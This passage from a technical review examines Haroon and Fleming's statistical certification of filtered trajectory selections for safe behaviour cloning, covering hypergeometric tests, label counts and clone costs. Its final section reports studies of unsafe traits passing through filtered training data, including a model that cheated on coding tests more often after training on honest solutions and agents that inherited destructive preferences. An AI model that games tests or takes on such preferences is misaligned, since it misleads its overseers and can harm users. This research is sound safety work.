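Later users of the data need to know when a selection is uncertified, because some uses are riskier without a certificate. Although the policy cloned from the fallback selection on Hopper had an average cost of 3, the average rose to 82 when Haroon and Fleming kept only the half of that selection with the highest returns, and one training run reached 289.

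Besides noting the refusal, a useful record would let someone else judge how the selection came about. For the pool of 2,000, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Uncertified; no bound on contamination |
| Test attempted | Target of 25% unsafe, 10% limit on false certificates, no other targets tried |
| Labelled sample | 200 trajectories, drawn uniformly after the scores were fixed |
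| Safe trajectories in the sample | 60; estimate 30%, 90% lower bound 26% |
| Rule for the size | Lower bound; minimum of 50 not needed |
| Trajectories selected | 515 |
| Labelled trajectories among them | 52, of which 18 unsafe |
| Removed after labelling | The 18 known unsafe trajectories, leaving 497 |

Based on the 18 unsafe trajectories out of 52, we estimate that about a third of the selection was unsafe before the removal. This estimate should not be reported as a limit. Removing the unsafe trajectories is optional. Haroon and Fleming point out that dropping trajectories already known to be unsafe can only improve a selection, although they kept such trajectories in their published results.

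## Certifying a cut-off with a small labelled sample

The labelled trajectories above a cut-off give an estimate of how much of that selection is unsafe. If a user wants at most a quarter of it to be unsafe, keeping the largest selection whose labelled members meet that target is unreliable. With several cut-offs to choose from, this rule tends to pick one where the labelled sample happens to look safer than the whole selection. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, tested a rule of this kind with a target of at least 90 per cent correct items. In more than half of 100 runs, fewer than 65 per cent of the selected items were correct. Haroon and Fleming instead use a statistical test that limits how often the selection misses its target.

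### Each cut-off as a hypothesis

Their test follows a general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The method takes a trained model with an adjustable setting and looks for values that keep an error rate below a chosen limit. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is how confident a model must be before it attaches a label to an image, and the error rate is the share of wrong labels. For filtering, the setting is the cut-off and the error rate is the contamination of the selection.

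The user chooses two numbers in advance. The target α is the highest acceptable contamination, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of certifying a selection that exceeds it. Haroon and Fleming use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The method then has four steps:

1. Fix a list of cut-offs before drawing the labelled sample. Haroon and Fleming use twelve, which keep the top 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 70 per cent of the pool.
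2. For each cut-off, state the hypothesis that the selection's contamination is above α.
3. Compute a p-value, which is the probability of a sample at least as clean as the observed one if the selection were only just over the target.
4. Accept a cut-off only if its p-value is at most δ.

The method therefore treats a cut-off as bad until the labels make that implausible. If the labels are too few or too mixed, it accepts no cut-off.

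### Testing one cut-off

Suppose a pool has 2,000 trajectories and the strictest cut-off keeps the top 300. The user labels 200 trajectories drawn at random from the whole pool, and 30 of them, the expected number, are in the top 300. The target allows at most a quarter of the selection to be unsafe, so the selection misses it if 76 or more of the 300 trajectories are unsafe.

If it contained exactly 76, the probability of finding i unsafe trajectories among the 30 labelled ones would be

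P(i) = C(76, i) × C(224, 30 − i) / C(300, 30)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement from a finite collection. For k observed unsafe trajectories, the p-value is P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k).

| Unsafe among the 30 labelled | p-value | Result at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | Accept |
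| 4 | 0.080 | Accept |
| 5 | 0.177 | Do not accept |

To certify the cut-off, the sample can contain at most four unsafe trajectories out of 30. That is 13 per cent, about half the 25 per cent the target allows. Five would be 17 per cent, still well below the target, but a selection with 76 unsafe trajectories would produce a sample with five or fewer more than one time in six.

For a selection of N trajectories, m of them labelled, the test replaces 300 with N, 30 with m, and 76 with the smallest whole number above αN. The exact formula matters with so few labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly use a more general p-value that also works for errors measured on a continuous scale, but with 30 labels, a test using that p-value would accept at most two unsafe trajectories instead of four.

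### Working down the ranking

Testing twelve cut-offs raises the chance that a bad one passes because of a lucky sample. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ = 0.1 by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0083. Haroon and Fleming avoid this correction by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops at the first cut-off that fails and certifies the last one that passed.

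In the example, the first three tests might go like this:

| Selection | Labelled trajectories in it | Unsafe among them | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 300 | 30 | 4 (13%) | 0.080 | Accept |
| Top 400 | 40 | 6 (15%) | 0.079 | Accept |
| Top 500 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0.24 | Stop |

The procedure certifies the top 400 and does not test the remaining nine cut-offs. In Haroon and Fleming's tests with 200 labels, the fixed order produced a certificate for PointGoal1 in 65 per cent of samples, compared with 30 per cent for Bonferroni. For Walker2d, the figures were 51 and 30 per cent.

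The drawback is that if the top 15 per cent fails the first test, the procedure certifies no cut-off, even if the top 25 per cent would have passed. Starting with a stricter cut-off would not help, because too few labels would fall above it. The top 5 per cent of the example pool contains 100 trajectories, of which a sample of 200 would typically include ten. A single unsafe trajectory among the ten gives a p-value of 0.21, so all ten would have to be safe to pass. If a tenth of the 100 were unsafe, all ten would be safe only about a third of the time. If a tenth of the top 300 were unsafe, a sample with 30 labels there would pass 83 per cent of the time.

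### Why false certificates are rare

The procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most δ, and the proof takes four steps.

1. *The labelled part of a selection is a fair sample of it.* The user draws the 200 trajectories at random after fixing the scores. Given that 30 of them are in the top 300, every set of 30 from those 300 is equally likely.

2. *A bad selection passes its own test with probability at most δ.* In the example, a selection with exactly 76 unsafe trajectories passes only if the sample contains four or fewer of them, which has probability 0.080. With more than 76, low counts are less likely still. To see this, imagine drawing 30 trajectories from a selection with 76 unsafe ones, then changing some of the safe trajectories to unsafe. The count in the sample can only stay the same or rise.

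3. *A false certificate requires passing one particular test.* Go through the cut-offs in order and find the first whose selection is really over the target. Nobody knows which one it is, but the pool and the scores determine it before the sample is drawn. The procedure can't skip a test, so it can certify this cut-off or a later one only if this one passes.

4. *That test passes with probability at most δ*, by the second step. A false certificate therefore has probability at most δ too, however many cut-offs are on the list.

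The procedure does not assume that the score is accurate or that stricter cut-offs give cleaner selections, so a bad score leaves the user without a certificate rather than with a false one. If the score were random and 70 per cent of the pool were unsafe, about 210 of the top 300 trajectories would be unsafe. The chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories in a labelled sample of 30 would be practically zero, and the procedure would not certify the cut-off.

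The scores only have to be final before the user draws the labelled sample, so the comparisons that train the score can come from the same pool, as they do in Haroon and Fleming's experiments.

To check their implementation, they ran the test on simulated samples from nine of the main tasks and five from BulletSafetyGym, with three training runs of the score per task and samples of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. For each combination they drew 2,000 samples and counted the false certificates. The highest rate was 0.078, on CarGoal1 with 400 labels, and its 95 per cent interval of 0.067 to 0.091 is below the limit of 0.1. Larger samples let the procedure get further down the list, so it more often reaches selections that are only slightly over the target, such as one at 25.1 per cent on CarGoal1.

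These rates are shares of all samples, including those that led to a refusal, so the share of issued certificates that are false can be higher.

### When the procedure refuses

A refusal can mean that no cut-off on the list meets the target α, or that one does but the sample did not provide enough evidence of it. The purity margin, which is α minus the lowest contamination that any cut-off on the list achieves, distinguishes the two cases. If the cleanest selection is 18 per cent unsafe and the target is 25 per cent, the margin is 7 percentage points.

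If the margin is negative, every selection on the list exceeds the target, so any certificate would be false. The proof above limits the chance of a certificate to 10 per cent, however many labels are used. If the margin is positive, adding labels eventually leads to a certificate, provided the strictest cut-off is within the target.

Haroon and Fleming also derive an exact formula for the chance of a certificate. The procedure certifies something exactly when the first cut-off passes, so only that test matters:

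P(certificate) = Σ P(m) × P(k is low enough to pass | m), summed over m

Here m is the number of labelled trajectories in the strictest selection, and k is the number of those that are unsafe. Both follow hypergeometric distributions. The distribution of m depends on the sizes of the pool, the selection and the sample, and that of k depends on the number of unsafe trajectories in the selection. The quality of the score affects the result only through that number.

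For the example pool, with exactly 30 labels in the top 300, the formula gives these chances:

| True contamination of the top 300 | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 2% |

A selection that comfortably meets the target can fail the test about half the time, so a failure after 200 labels is weak evidence that the selection is bad.

The formula closely matches the simulations, with an average error of 0.019 across 100 combinations of task, training run and sample size. Chance variation in the simulations would produce about that much error. To test margins near zero, Haroon and Fleming built 198 artificial pools by removing safe or unsafe trajectories from the nine real pools. They kept the scores fixed and repeated the test on 200 samples from each artificial pool. The share of samples that led to a certificate never exceeded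 8 per cent where the margin was zero or negative. The share rose steeply as the margin increased above zero, reaching almost 100 per cent at about 20 points.

Changes to the score work in the same way. Training the score on 10-step clips instead of 30-step ones lowered the average margin over the nine tasks from about zero to −7 points, and the average chance of a certificate from 22 to 10 per cent. With 50-step clips, neither changed much.

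### Four certificates

In the main experiments, the procedure issued certificates on four of the fifteen tasks. The table shows the accepted test for each and the true contamination of the selection, which Haroon and Fleming could check with the simulator. The last column gives the share of fresh 200-label samples that would lead to a certificate.

| Task | Share of the pool certified | Labels in the selection | p-value | True contamination | Fresh samples that certify |
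|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15% | 28 | 0.014 | 19% | 24% |
| Walker2d | 25% | 42 | 0.027 | 14% | 49% |
| CarGoal1 | 15% | 31 | 0.068 | 18% | 33% |
| PointGoal1 | 15% | 28 | 0.044 | 12% | 65% |

All four selections met the target of 25 per cent, but PointGoal1 is the only task on which a fresh sample would lead to a certificate more than half the time. Among the other eleven tasks, CarGoal2 has the highest chance of a certificate, at about 16 per cent. Drawing one sample for each of the fifteen tasks should produce about two certificates on average.

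Three of the four certificates cover only the strictest selection, so a user who needs more data would have to use a looser selection that is not certified. Each accepted test also used only 28 to 42 of the 200 labels, because the rest fell below the cut-off.

A looser target makes certificates much more common. In the simulations, certificates were possible at α = 0.40 on eight of the nine tasks, all except Hopper. At 0.10 they were possible on almost none, and at 0.05 no task produced one. The share of safe trajectories in the pool also matters. On CarRun, a BulletSafetyGym task where 46 per cent of the trajectories are safe, nearly every sample of 200 led to a certificate at the usual target of 0.25.

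### The number of labels needed

Haroon and Fleming extended the simulations to larger samples to find how many labels give an even chance of a certificate.

| Task | Purity margin, in percentage points | Labels for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 20.9 | 64 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.7 | 140 |
| Walker2d | 11.0 | 203 |
| CarGoal1 | 7.9 | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.1 | 501 |
| DroneRun | 4.6 | 728 |
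| CarGoal2 | 3.7 | 1,064 |
| Swimmer | 1.4 | More than 3,200 |
| Six other tasks | Zero or negative | Never |

For the seven tasks with an exact figure, the number of labels is roughly 5.3 divided by the margin (as a fraction) to the power 1.61, so halving the margin about triples the number of labels. Someone who needs the certificate may want a better than even chance of getting it. On PointGoal1, a 90 per cent chance takes about 360 labels.

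The fitted curve predicts about 5,000 labels for Swimmer, more than there are trajectories in its pool. Yet Swimmer's fallback selection was well within the target, probably because the margin of 1.4 points describes the strictest cut-off. Haroon and Fleming define the margin by the best cut-off in their main text and by the first (strictest) one in an appendix. The two margins are the same when the ranking is good at the top, but the highest scores are often unreliable, and a larger selection can then be cleaner than a smaller one.

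Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that could help in such cases by starting from several points in the list and dividing δ among them. With two starting points, each test would need a p-value of at most 0.05, but a poor result for the top 15 per cent would no longer end the search. Haroon and Fleming compared their procedure only with methods that divide δ across all twelve cut-offs, so it's unclear whether two starting points would do better than one.

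A user can estimate the chance of getting a certificate from the labels already above the first cut-off. The estimates are good where certificates are common but too high where they are rare. They averaged 59 per cent on PointGoal1, where the true chance was 65 per cent, and 16 per cent on PointGoal2, where it was 5 per cent.

Such an estimate can show whether more labels are worth collecting. But if the first 200 lead to a refusal and the user adds another 200 and tests again, the probability that at least one test gives a false certificate can approach 20 per cent. A user who might want a second attempt should plan for it, for instance by using δ = 0.05 for each test.

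### Guarantees on average and guarantees on errors overall

The most closely related statistical method that Haroon and Fleming name is conformal selection (Jin and Candès, 2023). It also screens candidates using a model's scores, but it limits the share of bad candidates among those it selects only on average over repeated samples. This average can meet a target even when many samples exceed it. For example, if contamination were 15 per cent in seven samples out of ten and 45 per cent in the other three, the average would be 24 per cent, which meets a target of 25 per cent although 30 per cent of samples exceed it. A certificate with δ = 0.1 allows contamination to exceed the target in at most 10 per cent of samples.

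A high-probability guarantee on contamination also implies a weaker guarantee on its average. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows this for sets of predicted labels, and the same argument works here. Contamination is at most α in all but a share δ of samples, and at most 100 per cent in the rest, so its average is at most α + δ − αδ. With Haroon and Fleming's settings, this limit is 32.5 per cent, counting a refusal as zero contamination. A user who cares only about the average could therefore get a tighter limit from a method designed to control the average.

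*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) certifies a different quantity with similar tools. It searches a collection for documents that meet a description, such as reviews that mention a billing problem. A cheap language model first classifies each document from an extract, then from the full text if its confidence is too low. If its confidence is still too low, the system passes the document to an expensive model. Two thresholds control when the system passes a document on. The system labels a random sample with the expensive model and certifies pairs of thresholds for which the final answers disagree with that model on at most, say, 10 per cent of the whole collection.

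A system can meet a limit on errors across the whole collection even when many of the documents it selects are irrelevant. Suppose 300 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and the system returns those 300 along with 300 irrelevant ones. It is wrong on only 3 per cent of the collection, but half of its selection is irrelevant. As He and colleagues point out, their certificate does not guarantee precision, the share of selected items that are correct.

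Their search has a separate starting point for each value of the first threshold. From each one, it tests values of the second threshold from strict to lenient and stops at the first failure. It divides δ across the values of the first threshold only. If no pair passes, the method uses the expensive model for every document. The equivalent in trajectory filtering would be to label the whole pool, which is practical only if the labeller has the time.

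### An earlier guarantee for selected data

Haroon and Fleming say they know of no earlier work that certifies the composition of a training set for offline reinforcement learning or imitation learning. They may be right about those fields, but the statistical aim is older. In 2020, Kang and colleagues introduced SUPG, a system designed to select items from a fixed dataset so that precision reaches a chosen target with high probability. It uses scores from a model that takes little compute to run, plus a limited number of accurate labels. If a trajectory counts as correct when it is within budget, precision of at least 75 per cent means contamination of at most 25 per cent. Haroon and Fleming do not cite SUPG.

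Kang and colleagues also considered training data. In one of their examples, a self-driving car company wants to find video frames in which its labelling service has missed a pedestrian. This requires high recall, meaning that the search finds most of the faulty frames, whereas a contamination limit concerns precision. They suggest that the method would suit other cases where the quality of a training dataset matters, but they did not train a policy on the selected data or apply the method to trajectories.

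Haroon and Fleming's main statistical advance is a guarantee that holds for small samples. SUPG's guarantee is exact only as the sample grows without limit, because it assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. With few labels, this approximation can be very inaccurate. For example, if ten labelled trajectories are all safe, the estimated variation is zero, so the formula gives a lower limit of 100 per cent for precision. To reduce this risk, SUPG considers cut-offs only in steps of 100 labelled items, and Kang and colleagues found the approximation reliable above that size, but the strictest selection in Haroon and Fleming's tests usually has about 30 labels.

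The exact formula for the chance of getting a certificate is also new. SUPG has no such formula, so a user can't use SUPG to work out in advance how many labels are likely to be enough.

### Putting the labels where they count

SUPG does not spread its labels evenly. It samples in two stages:

1. Use half the labels to find an upper limit on the number of correct items in the dataset. Items with higher scores are more likely to be drawn, with a probability that depends on the square root of the score. A tenth of the probability is spread evenly in case the scores are misleading.
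2. Work out the largest selection that could still meet the target. If a pool of 2,000 has at most 600 safe trajectories and the target precision is 75 per cent, no selection of more than 800 can reach it. Spend the other half of the labels within that range.

In Kang and colleagues' tests, this method found many more correct items than uniform sampling at the same precision target. But they used 1,000 to 10,000 labels, and correct items made up only 0.1 to 4 per cent of most datasets. The advantage shrank as correct items became more common. Safe trajectories make up far more than 4 per cent of the DSRL pools, so there is less to gain from searching for them.

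Trajectory filtering wastes labels in a different way. The decisive test concerns only the top 15 per cent of the pool, so a uniform sample of 200 puts about 170 labels elsewhere. If the user instead drew all 200 at random from the top 300 of the example pool, the hypergeometric test would still be valid, because the labels would be a fair sample of that selection. The test would certify the cut-off with up to 45 unsafe trajectories among the 200. If 20 per cent of the 300 were unsafe, the chance of a certificate would rise from 24 per cent to about 95 per cent.

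This simpler kind of targeting still allows the exact test, which SUPG's unequal sampling probabilities would rule out. But the user could not test larger selections without more labels, and would lose the estimate of the safe fraction that the procedure needs after a refusal. One compromise is to draw 100 labels from the whole pool and 100 from the top. Haroon and Fleming did not try any form of targeted sampling, which would probably have lowered their label counts.

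In a small pool, a user with 300 labels could more simply check every trajectory in the top 300 and remove the unsafe ones, leaving no contamination. The strictest selections in the two small PointCircle pools contain only about 135 and 165 trajectories, so the 200 labels would have covered all of either selection.

The statistical test is more useful when the pool is large. In a pool of 200,000 trajectories, the top 15 per cent contains 30,000, far too many to check. A random sample of 200 labelled trajectories would include about 30 from that top 15 per cent, and the test could still certify the cut-off if four of those 30 were unsafe.

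## How filtering changes the cloned policy

A selection with few unsafe trajectories is useful only if the clone trained on it stays within budget. To test this, Haroon and Fleming trained five clones from different random seeds for each filter on each of the fifteen tasks, and ran each clone for 100 episodes. At each step the clone took the average of the actions it had learned for that state, which removes the random variation in the recorded actions. A filter counts as safe on a task if the average cost over its five clones is within budget.

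### Cost and reward on fifteen tasks

The main comparison tests cloning the whole pool against BC-Safe and two filters that rank the pool's trajectories by safety value. Haroon and Fleming cloned the whole pool only once per task. The learned filter keeps the estimated safe fraction without a statistical test. The full procedure keeps a certified selection where it can and otherwise uses the lower bound. Each cell below gives the average cost, then the average reward.

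| Task | Budget | Whole pool | BC-Safe | Learned filter | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 175 / 2,876 | 6 / 2,871 | 2 / 2,465 | 1 / 2,499 |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 / 993 | 18 / 365 | 33 / 1,238 | 3 / 998 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 / 120 | 37 / 119 | 15 / 106 | 59 / 116 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 37 / 17.5 | 13 / 10.4 | 12 / 8.3 | 9 / 7.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 159 / 42.0 | 44 / 36.8 | 82 / 35.3 | 87 / 35.8 |
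| Tasks within budget, of 15 | | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Cloning the whole pool met the budget only on Walker2d and CarGoal1. All three filters failed on PointButton2 and PointCircle2, and each failed on one other task, which was Hopper for the learned filter and Swimmer for the other two.

These counts support filtering more than certification. Eight of the full procedure's twelve safe tasks have no certificate, and the learned filter also reached twelve without any test. The averages for the other four probably include some uncertified selections, because a fresh labelled sample leads to a certificate only 24 to 65 per cent of the time on those tasks. For certified selections, the figures also include an extra step that keeps only the half with the highest returns, but this step changed the average reward by less than 4 per cent on each of the four tasks.

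Some clones can also be unsafe even when the average cost across clones is within budget. On PointCircle1, the full procedure's average cost was 17.5 against a budget of 25. When Haroon and Fleming ran each of the five clones for another 2,000 episodes, three had average costs between about 5 and 7, but the other two averaged 28 and 59. The longer test did not change the verdict on any of the fifteen tasks.

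### The loss of reward

The full procedure lost little reward on most velocity tasks compared with cloning the whole pool: none on Hopper, 1 per cent on Walker2d, 13 per cent on Ant and 18 per cent on HalfCheetah. It lost 39 to 59 per cent on the four Goal tasks. These percentages are rough because each whole-pool figure comes from a single clone.

The results look worse on the Button tasks. On three of the twelve safe tasks, PointButton1, CarButton1 and CarButton2, the filtered policy stays within budget but achieves very little. On PointButton1, the reward fell from 7.5 to −0.1. On CarButton1 and CarButton2, the whole-pool clones already had negative rewards, and the filtered clones did slightly better, at 1.0 and −0.9.

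Some loss of reward is unavoidable, because the recorded policies earned part of their reward by breaking the limit. But the full procedure loses more reward than staying within the budget requires. BC-Safe earned more on thirteen of the fifteen tasks, though often only slightly. On PointGoal1, BC-Safe earned 10.4 and the full procedure earned 7.2, and BC-Safe's cost was only half the budget. The safety value favours the least harmful trajectories, which are often the most cautious. Loosening the contamination target from 25 to 40 per cent raised the full procedure's reward on PointGoal1 to 9.9, at an average cost of 12.

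### Selections of the same size

Filtering changes both the amount of training data and its content. To separate the two effects, Haroon and Fleming tried other ways of choosing trajectories, each time choosing as many as there were safe trajectories in the pool.

| Selection rule | Tasks within budget, of 15 | HalfCheetah cost (budget 20) | PointGoal1 cost (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 84 | 37 |
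| Highest return | 0 | 105 | 38 |
| Lowest return | 8 | 109 | 20 |
| Highest safety value | 12 | 3 | 11 |

The last count includes Hopper, whose average cost rounds to exactly its budget of 20.

Random selections have about the same contamination as the pool, and their clones met the budget only on CarGoal1, so making the dataset smaller does not in itself make the clone safer. On Walker2d, the single clone of the whole pool had an average cost of 10, while the five clones of random selections averaged 73, which suggests that the whole-pool result was lucky.

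Clones trained on the highest-return trajectories earned more reward than clones trained on randomly selected ones on every task, but they also had a higher cost on twelve tasks. Clones trained on the lowest-return trajectories were safe on eight tasks, partly because some of them did almost nothing. On Swimmer, the lowest-return clones had an average cost of 1 and a reward of 4, compared with a reward of 120 for the whole-pool clone.

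The HalfCheetah result is more surprising. Its lowest-return trajectories have an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the whole pool, yet the clones trained on them had an average cost of 109, nearly three times that of their data. The clone trained on the whole pool stayed close to its data, with an average cost of 106. Even a perfect copy of the lowest-return trajectories would have been unsafe, because their average cost is twice the budget.

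Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that low-return trajectories are incoherent, so a clone reproduces neither their returns nor their costs. A trajectory can have a low return because the robot runs well for a while and then fails. Suppose that in every recorded episode the robot runs too fast for 40 steps, then falls and lies still. Each trajectory has a cost of 40. A clone learns to run from the early steps, and if it doesn't fall, it keeps running too fast and its cost keeps rising. The real trajectories may fail in other ways, but the example shows how a low total cost can depend on an accident that the clone doesn't repeat.

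### Contamination and the clone's cost

The controls suggest that cleaner selections give safer clones, and Haroon and Fleming measured how closely the two are related. For 235 selections, including controls, they compared contamination with the clone's cost relative to the budget. They subtracted each task's average from both measures so that differences in task difficulty would not affect the result. Contamination explained 41 per cent of the variation in cost, a correlation of about 0.64. Adding information about the safety scores of the kept trajectories raised the share explained to 49 per cent.

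Contamination and cost are probably less strongly related among the selections a user would have to choose between. The controls include selections that are mostly unsafe, and such extreme cases tend to strengthen a correlation. Across the 75 runs of the full procedure, again after allowing for differences between tasks, the rank correlation between contamination and cost was only 0.30, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

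Clones can also stay within budget when a good deal of their training data is contaminated. When the contamination target was loosened to 40 per cent, selections could be certified for eight tasks, and Haroon and Fleming trained clones on three different certified selections for each. For 22 of these 24 selections, the clones' average cost was within budget. The table shows three of the tasks, all with a budget of 25.

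| Task | Cleanest selection | Middle selection | Most contaminated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 28% unsafe, cost 11 | 30% unsafe, cost 14 | 32% unsafe, cost 16 |
| PointGoal2 | 26% unsafe, cost 16 | 32% unsafe, cost 16 | 37% unsafe, cost 22 |
| CarGoal1 | 29% unsafe, cost 10 | 32% unsafe, cost 9 | 36% unsafe, cost 9 |

One reason is that contamination doesn't measure how far a trajectory exceeds the budget. If the budget is 25, and 65 per cent of the selected trajectories have a cost of 5 while the other 35 per cent have a cost of 40, contamination is 35 per cent, well above a 25 per cent target. But the average cost is about 17, so a clone that reproduced this average would meet the budget.

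Low contamination does not guarantee a safe cloned policy. BC-Safe's selections contain no unsafe trajectories, but its clones still exceeded the budget on Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2.

### When cloning every safe trajectory fails

BC-Safe's clones had an average cost of 33 on PointButton2 and 44 on PointCircle2, against a budget of 25. Both pools contain safe trajectories, so these results support the narrower conclusion that cloning those trajectories isn't enough to meet the budget. Because BC-Safe filters perfectly, Haroon and Fleming conclude that the fault lies in the pools' contents, and they treat both pools as having no usable safe subset.

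The diagnosis fits PointButton2 fairly well. BC-Safe's clones were consistently over budget there, and the learned filter and the full procedure came close but also missed it, with costs of 30 and 28. The only filter in these experiments that met the budget was a classifier trained on 100 budget labels, and its success, at a cost of 24.5, may be chance. The lucky starts described earlier could explain the failures, since they would leave the clone few examples of steering around hazards, but Haroon and Fleming do not test this.

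On PointCircle2, by contrast, the problem looks more like unreliable cloning than a lack of safe behaviour to copy. Classifiers trained on 100 and 400 labels gave clones with average costs of 22 and 13. CDT, the sequence model that aims for a target cost, had an average cost of 10 when Haroon and Fleming set its target to 5, and its reward of 40 was higher than that of any filter in the main comparison. CDT uses the cost of every step, so the comparison is not equal, but it shows that the pool holds enough information for a safe policy. BC-Safe's cost also varied widely between runs, with a 95 per cent interval of ±21 around its average of 44.

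### Generating data instead of filtering it

If a pool really lacks suitable trajectories, no filter can supply them. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, generate new ones. They use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. The method works as follows:

1. Take short stretches of recorded states, add noise, and train the network to predict the noise from the noisy stretch and its total cost and reward. In some training examples, hide the totals, so that the network also learns to work without them.
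2. To generate a stretch, start from random noise and choose a target reward and a target cost no higher than the limit. At each step, remove noise according to the estimate

   n = n₀ + w(n₁ − n₀)

   where n₀ is the network's estimate without the targets, n₁ is its estimate with them, and a larger w pushes the result harder towards the targets.
3. The result contains only states. Use a second network to infer the action that leads from each state to the next, and two more to estimate rewards and costs.
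4. Train an offline safe reinforcement learning method on the generated data. Yao and colleagues use BCQ-Lag, which favours actions similar to those in its training data and penalises cost.

Because the model works with short stretches, it can combine the safe parts of trajectories that a filter would discard.

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on six BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 20, using "tempting" datasets, in which safe trajectories are rare. OASIS stayed within the limit on all six tasks. FISOR, the safest of the eight other methods they tested, did so on five, with lower reward than OASIS on four of them and equal reward on the fifth. When they trained BCQ-Lag directly on the recorded data, its cost was about two to five times the limit on every task, so the improvement comes from the generated data. Giving more weight to recorded data with low cost and high reward worked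 when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but not when it was tempting.

The main experiments don't include PointButton2 or PointCircle2, so it is unclear whether OASIS would solve either. The method also needs a cost for every recorded step, and its networks could generate movements the real robot cannot make. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's expected discounted cost can exceed the limit. The bound multiplies the combined error of the diffusion model, the action network and the final learner by 2c/(1 − γ), where c is the highest possible step cost and γ is the discount factor. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so the bound is informative only if the errors are very small.

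Certification would also be difficult because a labeller can judge whether a recorded episode went over budget, but a generated stretch isn't part of any episode and its costs are only estimates.

### Swimmer's clean selection

On Swimmer, the cloned policies far exceeded the cost budget of 20, even though the full procedure's uncertified selection was well within the contamination target. The table compares this result with those from other selections from the same pool, with 95 per cent intervals for the cost.

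| Selection | Contamination | Average cost of the clones |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0% | 37 ± 31 |
| Full procedure | 14.5% | 59 ± 62 |
| Classifier trained on 200 budget labels | 15% | 21 ± 23 |
| Certified with a 40% target, cleanest | 23% | 12 ± 6 |
| Certified with a 40% target, middle | 33% | 96 ± 111 |
| Certified with a 40% target, most contaminated | 45% | 66 ± 61 |

The safest clones were trained on a selection in which 23 per cent of the trajectories were unsafe. Clones trained on a selection with no unsafe trajectories averaged well over budget, so even a certificate of zero contamination would not have prevented that failure.

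The wide intervals suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the training run. This may be because of how the task defines cost. A robot that swims just below the speed limit has no cost, but one that swims slightly faster can incur a cost at step after step. A small copying error could therefore turn a safe episode into one with a very high cost. The pool doesn't rule out a safe policy, since CDT with a target of 5 had an average cost of 7 and a reward of 157, which was higher than any clone's in the main comparison.

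Haroon and Fleming say that training on clean data produces an unsafe policy on exactly one task, Swimmer. They leave out PointButton2 and PointCircle2, where BC-Safe's clones were also unsafe after training on perfectly clean data. They blame those two failures on the pools, because a policy cloned from every safe trajectory already exceeds the budget there, but the same is true of Swimmer.

### DroneRun's collapse

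A policy can also meet its budget by not doing the task. Haroon and Fleming found the clearest example when they applied the full procedure, with settings unchanged, to five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 10. The table gives cost and reward for the procedure, cloning the whole pool, and CDT trained on the whole pool with a target cost of 2.

| Task | Whole pool | Full procedure | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
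| BallRun | 52 / 825 | 7 / 329 | 7 / 447 |
| BallCircle | 24 / 601 | 0 / 307 | 9 / 598 |
| CarCircle | 65 / 364 | 3 / 152 | 7 / 377 |
| CarRun | 1 / 565 | 6 / 472 | 8 / 570 |
| DroneRun | 37 / 383 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 399 |

The procedure met the budget on all five tasks, but on DroneRun the reward fell from 383 to 42. BC-Safe's clones also had no cost there but earned a reward of 160. Haroon and Fleming call the whole-pool clone safe and present DroneRun as a task that didn't need filtering, but their results give that clone an average cost of 36.5, more than three times the budget. Some correction was therefore necessary, and CDT's result shows that a correction could have kept the reward.

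DroneRun episodes can end early, which may explain BC-Safe's loss of reward. A drone that crashes soon after take-off has little time to incur cost, so its trajectory may count as safe, and a clone could learn to crash. This explanation is weaker for the learned score, which had almost no correlation with episode length on this task. OASIS had a similar loss of reward on a different DroneRun dataset. It met the limit of 20, but its normalised reward was 0.13, compared with 0.62 for plain cloning.

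Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that their procedure cannot detect such a collapse. The contamination test does not use reward, and a useless policy can have a perfect safety record. Comparing the selection's average return with the pool's before training could easily give a warning, although HalfCheetah's lowest-return clones show that a clone may not reproduce the returns in its data.

### Traits that survive filtering in language models

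Language models can pick up a trait from training data even after researchers filter out every visible sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told a model to love a particular animal, had it write number sequences, discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy often came to favour the same animal, but the effect reversed for some animals and was almost absent in one of the three models tested. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a preference for destructive actions could pass to a new agent through filtered, harmless-looking trajectories, though results varied widely between runs. The comparison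 with robot clones is loose, because these students usually start as copies of the model that produced the data, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models. Both experiments also used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They prompted a model to cheat on coding tests, kept only its honest solutions, and trained it on those without the prompt. It then cheated more often than before, probably because much of the reasoning 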